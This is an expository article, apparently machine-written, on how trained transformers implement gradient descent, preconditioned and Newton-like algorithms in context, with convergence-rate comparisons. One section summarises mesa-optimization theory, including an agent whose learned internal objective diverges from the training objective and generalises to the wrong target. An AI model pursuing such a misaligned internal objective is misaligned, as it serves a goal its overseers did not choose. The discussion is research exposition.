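# Optimization algorithms that form inside trained transformers: analysis with numerical optimization theory

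## What an optimizer inside a network is and how numerical analysis judges one

Transformers are the neural networks behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence, such as the words of a prompt, and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts numbers in the network called weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The transformer's predictions can still improve as a prompt supplies more examples of a task. For example, after a few French words paired with their English translations, a language model will usually translate the next French word correctly. Improvement from examples in the input, without any change to the weights, is called in-context learning.

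In small transformers trained on numerical problems, the computation that turns the examples into a better prediction can look a lot like a textbook optimization algorithm, one that starts from a poor solution and repeatedly corrects it. An internal optimizer is an optimization algorithm that a network learns during training and runs whenever it makes a prediction. Numerical analysis, the branch of mathematics that studies how quickly and reliably computations reach their answers, has theorems about most of the algorithms a network might be using. Researchers can test a trained network against these theorems, for instance by comparing how fast its error falls with the rate predicted for a known method.

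### The forward pass and attention

A transformer's forward pass computes the prediction from the input. Each position in the sequence has a vector, and a stack of layers updates these vectors in order. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Iterative algorithms similarly keep an estimate and add corrections to it.

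Attention works as follows. Write hᵢ for the vector at position i. Three trained matrices turn it into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The inner product qᵢ·kⱼ measures how well the query at position i matches the key at position j. Softmax attention, the standard form, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√m) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ·kᵣ/√m),

where m is the length of the key vectors. The output at position i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values. In language models the sums run only over positions up to i, so that no position has access to later ones. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

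Linear attention drops the exponential and the normalization, so its output is Σⱼ (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ. Queries, keys and values are each linear in the layer's input vectors h, so the output is a polynomial of degree three in those vectors. The weights can be negative, and a head can no longer focus sharply on one position, but the algebra is simple enough to prove exact theorems.

### The regression task

Language tasks are poorly suited to finding out which algorithm a network runs, because the model may have seen the task in training and simply recognize it. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) proposed a cleaner test, which much of the later work has adopted. Each prompt has its own hidden weight vector w, drawn at random. The prompt lists inputs x₁, x₂, … with their outputs yᵢ = w·xᵢ, then gives a query input x, for which the network must predict w·x. Because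 w is new in every prompt, the network's weights cannot store the answer, so the network must use the examples to work it out.

Garg and colleagues used inputs with d = 20 coordinates and drew every coordinate of x and w from a standard normal distribution. Their network was a GPT-2-style softmax transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads and 9.5 million parameters. They trained it from scratch, without any text, for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each. They measured squared error divided by d, so a model that always outputs zero scores about 1.

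The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Ordinary least squares, the classical method for fitting a linear function, reaches zero error at 20 examples, since 20 noise-free equations determine 20 unknowns. With fewer examples, no method can recover w fully, and least squares returns the smallest weight vector that fits the data. The transformer also performed comparably to least squares in this case. Two simpler methods, averaging the outputs of nearby examples and averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, did far worse.

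Garg and colleagues checked whether the network could have memorized weight vectors and picked the closest. Training used 32 million weight vectors, and the best match among them would leave an error of around 0.2. When they cut the training set to 10,000 distinct vectors, the best match would leave an error of around 0.5, yet the network's error stayed similar. They also computed how the prediction changes as the query changes. With 20 or more examples, the direction of that change lined up almost perfectly with w.

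This is strong evidence that the network does something equivalent to linear regression, at least on inputs like those in training, but it doesn't show how. Many methods reach the same least-squares solution, and a network could get roughly the right answer without optimizing anything in an interesting sense.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

Alignment researchers had drawn this distinction between behavior and mechanism three years earlier. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search, and the optimizing was done by the human who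 designed it.

Their other definitions build on this one. The *base optimizer* is the learning algorithm that trains the network, usually some form of gradient descent, and the *base objective* is the criterion it uses to choose among possible networks. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to choose among its possible outputs is the *mesa-objective*, or internal objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level below instead of above. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm and does not imply a separate agent inside it. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and researchers dispute whether in-context regression meets their definition.

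In the regression task, the base objective is the average prediction error over all the prompts that training draws, as a function of the network's millions of weights. A natural candidate for the internal objective is the squared error on the examples in one prompt, as a function of a 20-dimensional estimate of w. The two objectives therefore differ even when everything works as intended, and a low value of one does not guarantee a low value of the other.

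Alignment researchers care about the match because programmers choose only the base objective, and training favors whatever internal objective scores well on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, so training cannot separate them. The agent may then navigate skillfully to the wrong thing when it is placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors. The researchers call the task of matching the internal objective to the base objective inner alignment. Outer alignment is the separate task of making the base objective capture what the programmers want. The worry is that a system's competence may carry over to new situations when its objective does not, since a capable optimizer with the wrong target can do more damage than a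 system that stops working. Hubinger and colleagues judged in 2019 that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

### Least squares and gradient descent

For n examples, the least-squares loss of a candidate w is

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)².

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let y be the vector of outputs. The gradient of the loss is Sw − b, where S = XᵀX/n is the Gram matrix of the context data divided by n, and b = Xᵀy/n. The loss is a quadratic bowl whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of S. Each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along its axis, large where the bowl is steep and small where it is flat. The loss is lowest where Sw = b.

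Gradient descent moves against the gradient with a step size η:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − η(Swₖ − b).

Starting from w = 0, the first step gives w = ηb, where b is the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. This estimate is one of the simple baselines that Garg and colleagues' transformer beat by a wide margin, so a single plain gradient step could not account for their results. For a query x, the prediction after this step is (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Zhao points out that attention can compute this kind of sum, with the inner products as scores and the outputs yᵢ as values.

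The right step size depends on the curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reviews the argument for a quadratic. Along an axis with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, which requires ηλ < 2. The steepest axis sets the limit for the whole problem, so stability requires ηλmax < 2. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and both errors die out. At η = 0.11 the factor on the steep axis is −1.2, so the iterate moves from side to side in growing swings, even though the error along the flat axis is still shrinking.

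Deep network training often breaks this rule without diverging. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest curvature of the training loss tends to rise until it reaches 2/η, then hovers at or just above that value while the loss continues to fall over long timescales. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise treats the quadratic limit as one that large-scale training often exceeds without instability. This is possible because a network's training loss is not quadratic. The least-squares loss inside a prompt is quadratic, so the limit is strict there for gradient descent with a constant step.

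### Condition number and preconditioning

The condition number κ = λmax/λmin is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The steepest axis limits the step size, which slows progress along the flattest axis. With η = 1/λmax, a safe and common choice, the error along the flattest axis is multiplied by 1 − 1/κ at each step. This is *linear convergence*, meaning that every step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error, and the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the general version for smooth, strongly convex functions, where a large κ again means slow progress.

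Even when the input distribution is not stretched in any direction, κ can be sizable. According to random-matrix theory, κ is roughly 30 for 40 standard normal inputs in 20 dimensions. With exactly 20 inputs, it is typically in the thousands, because the inputs nearly always cover some direction poorly. This may partly explain why Garg and colleagues' transformer had a visible error at 20 examples, where least squares had none.

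A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before the step, so the update becomes wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − ηP(Swₖ − b). Convergence then depends on the eigenvalues of PS instead of those of S. If the curvatures are 100 and 1, a P that divides the gradient by 100 along the steep axis and leaves the other axis unchanged makes both equal to 1, and one step with η = 1 reaches the solution. The ideal preconditioner is the inverse S⁻¹, which gives one-step convergence for any S. But if S⁻¹ were already known, the solution S⁻¹b could be computed directly, so practical preconditioners approximate S⁻¹ with less computation.

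Methods that use only gradients are first-order methods, and those that also use or approximate curvature are second-order. Newton–Schulz iteration belongs to the second group. It improves an estimate M of S⁻¹ using nothing except matrix multiplication and subtraction:

Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ(2I − SMₖ).

Some papers, including *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), call this method Iterative Newton. The matrix F = I − MS measures how far M is from the true inverse of S. One update changes F to I − 2MS + MSMS, which equals (I − MS)², or F². *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (Stotsky, 2022) shows that the error after k steps is therefore F₀ raised to the power 2ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows if every eigenvalue of F₀ is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The estimate of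 w after k steps is Mₖb.

A method has *quadratic convergence* when each step squares the error. Once the error is small, each step doubles the number of correct digits, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.0001, then 0.00000001. But squaring barely reduces an error close to 1. *Hierarchical Matrix Approximations of Hessians Arising in Inverse Problems Governed by PDEs* (2020) notes that Newton–Schulz converges only linearly in its early iterations, before quadratic convergence begins.

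### A worked example with κ = 100

This example uses a least-squares problem with λmax = 1 and λmin = 0.01. The goal is to reduce the error in w to one millionth of its starting value. To compare methods fairly, we measure the error in the norm that S defines, where the squared error is twice the excess loss. All the rates below hold in that norm.

Gradient descent with step 1/λmax multiplies the error on the flattest axis by 0.99 each time. It needs 0.99ᵏ ≤ 10⁻⁶, so

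k ≥ ln(10⁶)/(−ln 0.99) = 13.816/0.01005 ≈ 1,374.6,

or 1,375 steps. The best constant step, 2/(λmax + λmin), improves the factor to 99/101 and brings the count down to 691. General theorems can be more pessimistic than a calculation for quadratics. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that factor of 1 − 1/κ for the *squared* distance to the solution, over all smooth, strongly convex functions. Using that bound here would give 2,750 steps, twice the true requirement.

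Conjugate gradient is a cleverer first-order method. It combines all the gradient information collected so far and picks the point with the smallest error that such combinations can reach. The standard bound on its relative error is 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ, here 2(9/11)ᵏ. Setting this to 10⁻⁶ gives

k ≥ ln(2 × 10⁶)/ln(11/9) = 14.509/0.2007 ≈ 72.3,

or 73 steps. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) offers a slightly looser form that is easier to read, 2·exp(−2k/√κ), and it gives 73 as well.

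Newton–Schulz from M₀ = I/λmax starts with F₀ = I − S/λmax, whose largest eigenvalue is again 0.99. After k steps the error factor is 0.99 to the power 2ᵏ. Reaching the target requires 2ᵏ ≥ 1,374.6, so k ≥ 10.4, or 11 steps. The factor is 0.53 after six steps, 0.076 after eight, 0.000034 after ten, and about 10⁻⁹ after eleven. With this start, k steps of Newton–Schulz give exactly the same estimate of w as 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent from zero.

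| Method | Bound on relative error after k steps | Steps at κ = 100 | Steps at κ = 10,000 | Main work per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 1/λmax | (1 − 1/κ)ᵏ | 1,375 | about 138,000 | one matrix–vector product |
| Conjugate gradient | 2((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))ᵏ | 73 | 726 | one matrix–vector product |
| Newton–Schulz from I/λmax | (1 − 1/κ) to the power 2ᵏ | 11 | 18 | two matrix–matrix products |

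Fu and colleagues start Newton–Schulz from a multiple of S instead of a multiple of the identity, which keeps the estimate bounded when S has no inverse, as happens when there are fewer examples than dimensions. If M₀ = S/λmax² and κ = 100, the slowest factor becomes 1 − 1/κ² = 0.9999, and the iteration count rises from 11 to 18.

The conjugate gradient figure is an upper limit, often a loose one. Carson, Liesen and Strakoš (2022), in *Towards understanding CG and GMRES through examples*, stress that the method adapts to all the eigenvalues, whereas the bound uses only the two extremes. Convergence can therefore be fast even when κ is large, and a preconditioner that lowers κ more than another may not be faster. In exact arithmetic, the method also finishes in at most d steps, so a 20-dimensional regression problem takes no more than 20 steps, regardless of the bound.

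Step counts also leave out how much computation each step takes. With S already computed, a gradient step takes about d² multiplications, while the two matrix products in a Newton–Schulz step take about 2d³. At d = 20, that is 400 against 16,000. Newton–Schulz still needs fewer multiplications over the whole run, 176,000 compared with 550,000 for gradient descent, but above about 62 dimensions it needs more. At d = 20, conjugate gradient needs fewer than either, around 8,000 plus a little vector arithmetic.

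Engineers use Newton–Schulz inside language models to compute matrix inverses that are part of the architecture, and so are not internal optimizers. The linear-attention layers of Qwen3-Next, a language model from Alibaba, require the inverse of a triangular matrix. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) tested several ways to compute it. With six Newton–Schulz steps, the model scored 81.6% on ten subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a drop of 3.8% from its accuracy with twelve.

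The number of sequential steps usually limits an algorithm learned in training more than the number of multiplications does. Multiplications within a layer can run in parallel, but the layers run one after another, and Garg and colleagues' network had only 12. Their network's error was also much larger than one in a million. Its squared error of 0.0006 after 40 examples corresponds to an error in w of about one fortieth of the starting value. At κ = 100, gradient descent with step size 1/λmax would need 370 steps to guarantee even that accuracy, and Newton–Schulz starting from I/λmax would need 9.

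## How one attention layer takes a preconditioned gradient step

How much one layer can do matters a lot when a network has only a dozen. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives weights with which a single linear attention layer changes the prediction exactly as one gradient descent step on the prompt's examples would. The argument takes a few lines of algebra.

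### The one-step construction

Each example occupies one position, as the vector (xᵢ, yᵢ). The query input x occupies its own position, as the vector (x, −w₀·x), where w₀ is the estimate of w before the step. We call the last entry of each vector the output slot. If w₀ is zero, the query's output slot holds zero.

The query and key matrices keep the input part of each vector and erase the output slot, so the score between the query and example i is xᵢ·x. The value matrix turns (xᵢ, yᵢ) into (0, w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ), which puts the error of w₀ on example i into the output slot. A final projection multiplies everything by η/n. The layer therefore adds this amount to the query's output slot:

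(η/n) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

Starting from w₀, a gradient step with step size η changes the estimate by

Δw = −(η/n) Σᵢ (w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

The layer adds −Δw·x to the output slot, changing its value from −w₀·x to −(w₀ + Δw)·x. Flipping the sign gives the prediction of a linear model after one gradient step. The layer computes only this prediction for the query, and no vector in the network holds the updated weights w₀ + Δw.

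The same layer also changes each example's yⱼ to yⱼ − Δw·xⱼ. The error of w₀ on the changed yⱼ equals the error of w₀ + Δw on the original yⱼ, so a second layer with the same weights takes a second gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as updating the data instead of the model.

The sums run over the examples only, so the layer must leave the query out of the keys and values. If w₀ is zero, including the query makes no difference, because its value vector is then zero.

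In a case with three examples in two dimensions, the hidden weights are w = (2, −1), the step size is η = 1, and w₀ is zero. The query is x = (2, 1), so the correct answer is 3.

| Example | Input | Output | Score with the query | Output after one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The prediction after one layer is (2·2 + 1·3 − 1·1)/3 = 2. Gradient descent gives the same number, since the average of the products yᵢxᵢ is (1, 0), and (1, 0)·(2, 1) = 2. A second layer uses the changed outputs in the last column and adds (1·2 + 0·3 − 1·1)/3 = 1/3, which brings the prediction to 2.33. The condition number is 3, and from the second layer on, each layer leaves 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 of the previous error, which matches the rate for gradient descent.

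### What trained layers learn

Such weights exist, but training may not find them. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear attention layer on regression tasks with 10 examples in 10 dimensions. They drew each input coordinate uniformly from −1 to 1 and gave every task new hidden weights. They compared the trained layer with the constructed one, using the step size that worked best on average over 10,000 tasks for the constructed layer.

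On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Their predictions also changed with the query in almost the same way, so the two layers had fitted nearly the same linear model to each prompt.

Two different algorithms could still agree this closely on familiar data, so von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Multiplying a layer's key–query product by a constant and dividing its value product by the same constant leaves the layer's function unchanged. After correcting for this constant, they could average the trained weights with the constructed ones without increasing the loss, which suggests that the trained layer works the same way as the constructed one. The trained and constructed weight matrices also look similar when plotted.

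The trained layer and the gradient step also failed in similar ways. Both got worse together when the researchers scaled up the inputs. The researchers then applied each method repeatedly, although training had used the layer only once per prompt. Both quickly diverged, which means the best step size for a single step was above the stability limit 2/λmax on at least some prompts. When the researchers multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods reduced the loss steadily for 50 steps.

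The analysis so far assumes that each input shares one position with its output, which isn't how a language model receives them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on prompts that alternate between inputs and outputs. It reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Shortly before the loss fell, the first layer's result at each position began to depend strongly on the neighboring position. This suggests that the first layer joins each input to its output and the second takes the step. The researchers could not train this network with linear attention in the first layer, so they had to use softmax there.

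### From regression to next-token prediction

The training tasks in these experiments were regression problems, so some kind of regression algorithm was the expected outcome. Language models are trained on a less specific task, predicting the next token in a sequence. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) moved closer to that setting by training a network to predict the next vector at every position in a sequence s₁, s₂, …. A hidden matrix, new for each sequence, largely determines each vector from the one before.

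A sequence of this kind contains its own training examples, because each vector is the output that belongs to the previous one. The internal objective in the proposed explanation is the summed squared error of a linear model Φ on the pairs seen so far:

Lₜ(Φ) = ½ Σᵣ |sᵣ₊₁ − Φsᵣ|², with r running from 1 to t − 1.

The construction carries over almost unchanged. Each position holds the current vector, the previous vector and an initial prediction. Keys are computed from the previous vector and queries from the current one, while values contain the initial model's error. Because attention covers only earlier positions, the layer takes a separate gradient step for each position in parallel, using the data available at that position.

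Single linear layers trained on this task again implemented one gradient step almost exactly. The theory fitted the trained layer's outputs perfectly when it included the learned step size and starting model Φ₀. Each position received the current and previous vectors together, so this experiment doesn't test whether a network can learn to form the pairs. In a separate test on deeper softmax networks that received one vector per position, the previous vector could be read almost perfectly from the first layer's output.

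### The preconditioner and its two parts

If the key–query product is a matrix P instead of the identity, the score between example i and the query becomes xᵢᵀPx, and the layer takes a gradient step with preconditioner P. Training can set P to any fixed matrix, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) works out which one is best.

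Their Theorem 1 covers one linear attention layer and noise-free prompts with n examples. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance C, the matrix that S approaches as the number of examples grows, and the hidden weights are standard normal. Write λ₁, …, λd for the eigenvalues of C. The lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that takes one gradient step from zero with a preconditioner that shares the eigenvectors of C and has eigenvalues

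pᵢ = 1 / [((n+1)/n)λᵢ + (1/n) Σₖ λₖ].

The formula is easier to follow one axis at a time. After a preconditioned step from zero, the estimate of wᵢ is pᵢbᵢ, where b is again the average of the products yx. Its expected squared error is smallest when pᵢ = E[bᵢwᵢ]/E[bᵢ²]. The first average is λᵢ and the second is ((n+1)/n)λᵢ² + (1/n)λᵢ Σₖ λₖ, and their ratio is the formula. Ahn and colleagues also show that no other setting of the layer's weights does better, by splitting the loss into d convex pieces and checking that each piece has zero gradient at this solution.

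The denominator equals λᵢ + (λᵢ + Σₖ λₖ)/n. With only the first term, the preconditioner would be C⁻¹, which evens out the curvature of a typical prompt. The second term is a regularizer, needed because a prompt has a limited number of examples. On average bᵢ equals λᵢwᵢ, so dividing by λᵢ would recover wᵢ, but in any one prompt bᵢ also contains chance correlations with the other coordinates. Along a flat axis, where λᵢ is small, these correlations can easily exceed λᵢwᵢ, and dividing by λᵢ magnifies both. The second term limits this magnification and shrinks as n grows.

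Suppose there are 20 examples and the eigenvalues of C are 1 and 0.01. Then

p₁ = 1/(1.05 + 0.0505) ≈ 0.91 and p₂ = 1/(0.0105 + 0.0505) ≈ 16.4.

If the prompt's S equaled C, the curvatures after preconditioning would be 0.91 × 1 = 0.91 and 16.4 × 0.01 = 0.164, so the effective condition number would fall from 100 to about 5.5. The table shows the same calculation for other prompt lengths. Its last two columns give the expected squared error in the estimate of w along the flat axis, scaled so that guessing zero has an error of 1.

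| Examples | Preconditioner eigenvalues | Effective condition number | Flat-axis error, optimal preconditioner | Flat-axis error, C⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 and 1.9 | 26 | 0.98 | 51 |
| 20 | 0.91 and 16.4 | 5.5 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 0.99 and 66 | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 and 95 | 1.05 | 0.049 | 0.051 |

With 20 examples, preconditioning with the full inverse covariance would produce five times as much error along the flat direction as guessing zero. The optimal layer therefore makes only a small update in that direction.

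For a single layer, preconditioning improves predictions less than the drop in the condition number suggests. In the same example with n = 20, the expected squared prediction error is 0.1011 after the best plain gradient step and 0.0997 after the preconditioned step, compared with 1.01 for always predicting zero. The flat axis contributes so little to w·x that a better estimate along it barely reduces the error. A lower condition number matters much more when a network takes several steps.

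When C is the identity, every pᵢ equals n/(n + d + 1) and the preconditioner is just a step size. In this case, with 20 dimensions, the theorem implies that the best single linear layer would have an error of 0.51 after 20 examples and 0.34 after 40. The 12-layer network that Garg and colleagues trained in the same setting had errors of 0.02 and 0.0006.

The optimal preconditioner depends on the distribution of prompts but is the same for every prompt, so it can be a poor fit for data with a different covariance.

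### Noise, nonlinear targets and whether training gets there

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved closely related results for outputs with random noise of variance σ². The best predictor in that case is ridge regression, least squares with a penalty on large weights. They showed that the training loss of a linear layer equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's linear model and the ridge solution. Minimizing this loss therefore brings the layer as close to the ridge solution as its form allows. The layer cannot match the ridge solution exactly, because that requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs, while the layer's output is only a low-degree polynomial in those inputs.

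For standard normal inputs and weights, the best the layer can do is take one plain gradient step. In the notation used here, the paper's formula gives a step size of n/(n + d + 1 + σ²), so a larger noise variance σ² or dimension d makes the step smaller.

Mahankali and colleagues then made the outputs nonlinear, for instance by generating them with a randomly initialized neural network of any depth. The best linear attention layer still takes one gradient step on a linear least-squares loss. This is due more to the architecture than to the data, since one linear attention layer cannot fit a curved function. Their proof assumes that the distribution of target functions does not change when the inputs are rotated.

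These theorems all describe the global minimum of the training loss, which gradient descent might never reach because the loss is not convex in the layer's weights. As *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes, Ahn and colleagues found the optimal weights but did not prove that training converges to them. In 2023, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, does reach a global minimum for a single linear layer. They also proved that the layer found there takes one preconditioned gradient step when the input distribution is stretched. Their result concerns the average loss over all possible prompts, not the loss on a finite training set.

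### Several layers in a row

The proofs are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues first restrict the weights so that each layer ℓ changes only the output slots and has its own matrix Aℓ in the key–query product. Under this restriction, a network with L layers takes L gradient steps, with Aℓ as the preconditioner in step ℓ, so training amounts to a search over preconditioners.

Theorem 3 assumes inputs with covariance C and hidden weights with covariance C⁻¹. This is a standard normal problem whose inputs have been stretched and rotated. Multiplying by C⁻¹ in each step undoes this distortion. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 3 has no separate correction for each axis, because all axes are alike in the undistorted coordinates, so limited data affects only the overall step size.

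Theorem 3 shows that, among networks in which every Aℓ is a multiple of C⁻¹, there are some where the gradient of the training loss, taken over all choices of the matrices Aℓ, is arbitrarily close to zero. These networks are in effect critical points. A critical point may be the best solution, a saddle, or a poor local minimum, and Ahn and colleagues prove elsewhere in the paper that this loss can have more than one critical point. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that preconditioning with C⁻¹ is globally optimal.

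Evidence that training reaches this solution comes from an experiment in which Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer linear networks on prompts with 20 examples in 5 dimensions. The eigenvalues of C were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, for a condition number of 16, and the axes were rotated differently in each of five runs. The matrices started out random, but by the end of training all three were close to multiples of C⁻¹ and the loss was almost zero. The matrices had not moved any closer to multiples of the identity, so the networks had not learned plain gradient descent.

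This is good evidence about which preconditioner training selects, but weaker evidence that training selects preconditioned gradient descent at all, because the restricted weights could not express any other algorithm. When Ahn and colleagues let the layers also transform the inputs, the trained networks did so and ran a preconditioned version of GD++.

### ReLU and softmax attention

Most language models use softmax attention, so it matters how much of this depends on leaving the softmax out. Ahn and colleagues proved one result for ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and keeps positive ones. For standard normal inputs, and with one restriction on the weights, the best single layer has the same form as before with a different step size:

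1 / [½(n−1)/n + (d+2)/n].

A ReLU attention layer takes a gradient step on only the examples whose inputs have a positive inner product with the query, which are about half of them. For long prompts the step size approaches 2, which makes up for the missing half on average. The layer still loses information, however. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, its error would be 0.52, about what a linear layer achieves with 20 examples. Ahn and colleagues did not extend the ReLU theorem to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, so it does not cover preconditioning.

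Softmax adds an unwanted term to the gradient step. When a score s is small, exp(s) is close to 1 + s. The s gives the gradient step, but the 1 adds a plain average of the values. In the experiments of von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, a single softmax head could not match one gradient step. Two heads came much closer, because one can subtract the other's unwanted average. The trained weights showed this cancellation, but the two-head layer still had trouble reaching the loss of a gradient step. Layer normalization also made the match worse.

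In theory, longer prompts bring softmax attention closer to a gradient step. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance C and the query vector is q, weighting the inputs by exp(q·xᵢ) shifts their average to Cq. A softmax head that averages the outputs w·xᵢ with these weights then returns w·Cq, which is linear in q, as in a gradient step. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that as the prompt grows, the output of a softmax head points in the direction of one gradient step on the expected squared error. Only the direction matches, because the size of the output includes a factor that depends on the query. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) similarly compares the training of a softmax layer on long prompts with that of a linear layer on infinitely long ones.

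In their work on next-token prediction, von Oswald and colleagues tested complete networks with softmax attention, layer normalization and feed-forward layers. In a trained network, they recorded one attention layer's outputs on training sequences and trained a linear attention layer to reproduce them. They then replaced the original layer with the linear one and measured how much the network's loss rose.

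The linear replacement worked almost as well as the original from the second layer on when the vectors in the sequence had enough dimensions, but it failed in the first layer. This fits the idea that the first layer copies the previous vector into the current position. Softmax attention learns to copy easily by focusing sharply on one position. Linear attention can also copy, given suitable weights and position markers, but in the earlier experiment with separate inputs and outputs, training succeeded only with softmax in the first layer.

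This result counts against a rival explanation, in which the later layers find the most similar earlier vector and predict whatever followed it. That method also depends on sharply focused attention, so a linear layer should not be able to replace it, and it needs far more data as the number of dimensions grows. The test shows that these softmax layers behave almost linearly on data like their training data. The gradient-descent explanation requires this, but the test doesn't prove it, because a linear attention layer can do many things besides gradient descent.

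### Logistic regression by normalized gradient descent

For classification, softmax turns out to be an advantage. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied prompts in which each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane xᵢ lies. Write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ. A weight vector θ classifies example i correctly when θ·zᵢ is positive. The internal objective is the exponential loss, a close relative of the usual logistic one:

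L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ·zᵢ).

Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

−∇L(θ)/L(θ) = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σᵣ exp(−θ·zᵣ).

The weights aᵢ are softmax attention weights with scores −θ·zᵢ, so one softmax head can compute this direction exactly. Adding a multiple of it to θ is a step of normalized gradient descent. The step gives the most weight to the examples that θ gets wrong. For example, if three examples have θ·z equal to 2, 0 and −1, their weights are 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71.

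Zhang and Cao proved that a softmax network with L layers and one head per layer can take L such steps. As L grows, the direction of θ approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. The distance between the two directions shrinks in proportion to log(n)/L.

Zhang and Cao also proved that one layer trained to imitate a single step of *plain* gradient descent converges to a layer that takes a normalized step instead. Their proof assumes a random starting θ of length 1, Gaussian inputs of variance σ², and a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d². Softmax weights always sum to one, so the layer cannot scale its step with the loss as plain gradient descent does. This hardly matters on the training prompts. In high dimensions, a random θ has a loss close to exp(σ²/2) on nearly all of them, so plain and normalized steps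 differ by an almost constant factor, which the learned step size includes. This explanation is simpler than Zhang and Cao's interpretation, which is that transformers may discover algorithms different from the one they are trained to imitate.

The two algorithms behave differently when the layer is applied repeatedly, because plain gradient steps shrink as θ improves and the loss falls toward zero, while normalized steps do not. Zhang and Cao proved that applying the trained layer L times recovers the direction of the hidden weights with an error of order log(n)/L + d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee covers a broad family of input distributions, including uniform and Laplace distributions absent from training. However, the network in this setup has a dedicated place to store θ and learns from a teacher that takes gradient steps. The theorem doesn't show that a network trained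 only to predict labels would learn the same method.

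## How fast the error falls from layer to layer

If each layer of a transformer takes one step of an iterative algorithm, the error should fall from layer to layer at that algorithm's known rate. Measuring how fast the error falls can therefore narrow down which algorithm the transformer uses. For example, gradient descent needs hundreds of steps on a badly conditioned problem, so a 12-layer network that solves such a problem must be using a faster algorithm.

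### Matching layers to iterations

Fu and colleagues made this comparison with the same network and training setup as Garg and colleagues, using 12 layers, 8 heads, 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples per prompt. The network normally makes its prediction with a linear readout that turns the last layer's vector into a number. To get a prediction from an earlier layer, they froze the network and trained a new readout on that layer's vectors. The error fell with depth, and from layer 3 to layer 8 it fell superlinearly, meaning that each layer removed a larger fraction of the remaining error than the one before.

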